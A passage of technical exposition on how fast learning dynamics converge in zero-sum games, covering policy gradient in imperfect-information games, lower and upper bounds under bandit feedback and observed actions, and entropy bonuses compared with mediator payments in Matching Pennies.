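Kalogiannis and Farina (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, proved that for games of this kind, too, regularized policy gradient, including NPG, reaches an approximate equilibrium in its current policies. The number of updates and sampled games grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the accuracy required. The key step is showing that a policy far from optimal against the current opponent always has a steep gradient, so the regularized objective has no suboptimal local maxima. The proof also requires the players to take turns, with one learning faster than the other, and to explore. To explore, each player, with a small probability, picks one of its decision points at random at the start of a game and plays towards it.

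### When players see only their own payoffs

Many of the guarantees above assume that each player knows what all its actions would have earned on average. Learning is harder for a player that sees only the payoff of the action it took, and it gets harder as play converges. As column approaches its equilibrium mix, row's actions earn nearly the same, so row learns almost nothing about the game.

Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, turned this into a lower bound. They take a game like Matching Pennies and raise one payoff of row's first action by a small unknown ε and lower the other by ε, which moves row's equilibrium strategy but not column's. If column is δ away from one half, each round gives row information about ε in proportion to δ²ε². If column must keep δ below t^(−1/4) to converge, the sum of δ² over t rounds grows like √t, so row can't detect a shift smaller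 than about t^(−1/4). Forcing column to converge faster would only make row slower. No method can guarantee with high probability that the duality gap of the current strategies shrinks faster than t^(−1/4), whereas the gap of the averaged strategies can shrink like t^(−1/2).

Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues reached that limit, up to logarithmic factors, in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026). Their players don't communicate and don't know in advance how long they will train. Each player uses log-barrier regularization that slowly weakens, and the method extends to sequential games. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) studies the same kind of independent player in games with several states.

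Seeing the opponent's actions removes the obstacle, because row can then estimate each cell of the payoff table separately, even when the averages are equal. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* achieves a rate of t^(−1/2) by repeatedly estimating the table and solving a regularized version of the game. In *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, the players instead learn with a hidden pair of strategies and play a weighted average of them. With d actions each, the gap shrinks like √(d/t) up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about ten thousand rounds when the players see each other's actions and a hundred million when they don't.

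### Compared with outside payments

Changing the learning rule requires access to the learners. A developer who trains two agents against each other has that access, but a mediator dealing with other people's agents does not, and may be able to influence them only through payments.

In Matching Pennies, though, only one owner needs to agree to the change. If only row's learner has an entropy bonus, D falls whenever row is away from one half, and the pair still spirals in, at half the usual rate. Row doesn't lose overall in the running example, because its total winnings equal the fall in column's share of D, and that share is zero at both the start and the end.

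In the biased game, the same one-sided change, with τ = 1 for row and no bonus for column, brings the players to rest at (0.846, 0.977). Column stops changing only when its actions have equal payoffs, which requires row to play its exact equilibrium strategy. All of the bias therefore falls on column, even though only row has the bonus. This works for τ below about 1.17. A developer who plans to deploy only row could get an unexploitable policy this way without knowing the equilibrium or moving a reference.

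The choice of rule matters to an owner who worries about hostile opponents. Optimistic learners are still no-regret learners, but Wei and colleagues note that extragradient learners are not. A fixed entropy bonus slightly lowers the learner's payoff against a predictable opponent. With τ = 0.5, a row player facing a column player who always chooses tails still plays heads 1.8% of the time, which lowers its payoff by 0.036 per round.

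A mediator who uses damping payments has to know the equilibrium or search for it. Optimism and Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics need no target, and a moving reference finds one from the players' own strategies. The mediator could also use a moving reference, but would have to pay throughout the search and, if the learners are noisy, keep paying afterward. An entropy bonus produces the same motion as damping payments without requiring any payment.

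Neither intervention has a lasting effect on the learners, which return to plain NPG when a developer removes the bonus or a mediator stops paying. But a bonus costs nothing to maintain, so the developer can leave it on until training ends and then freeze the policy.
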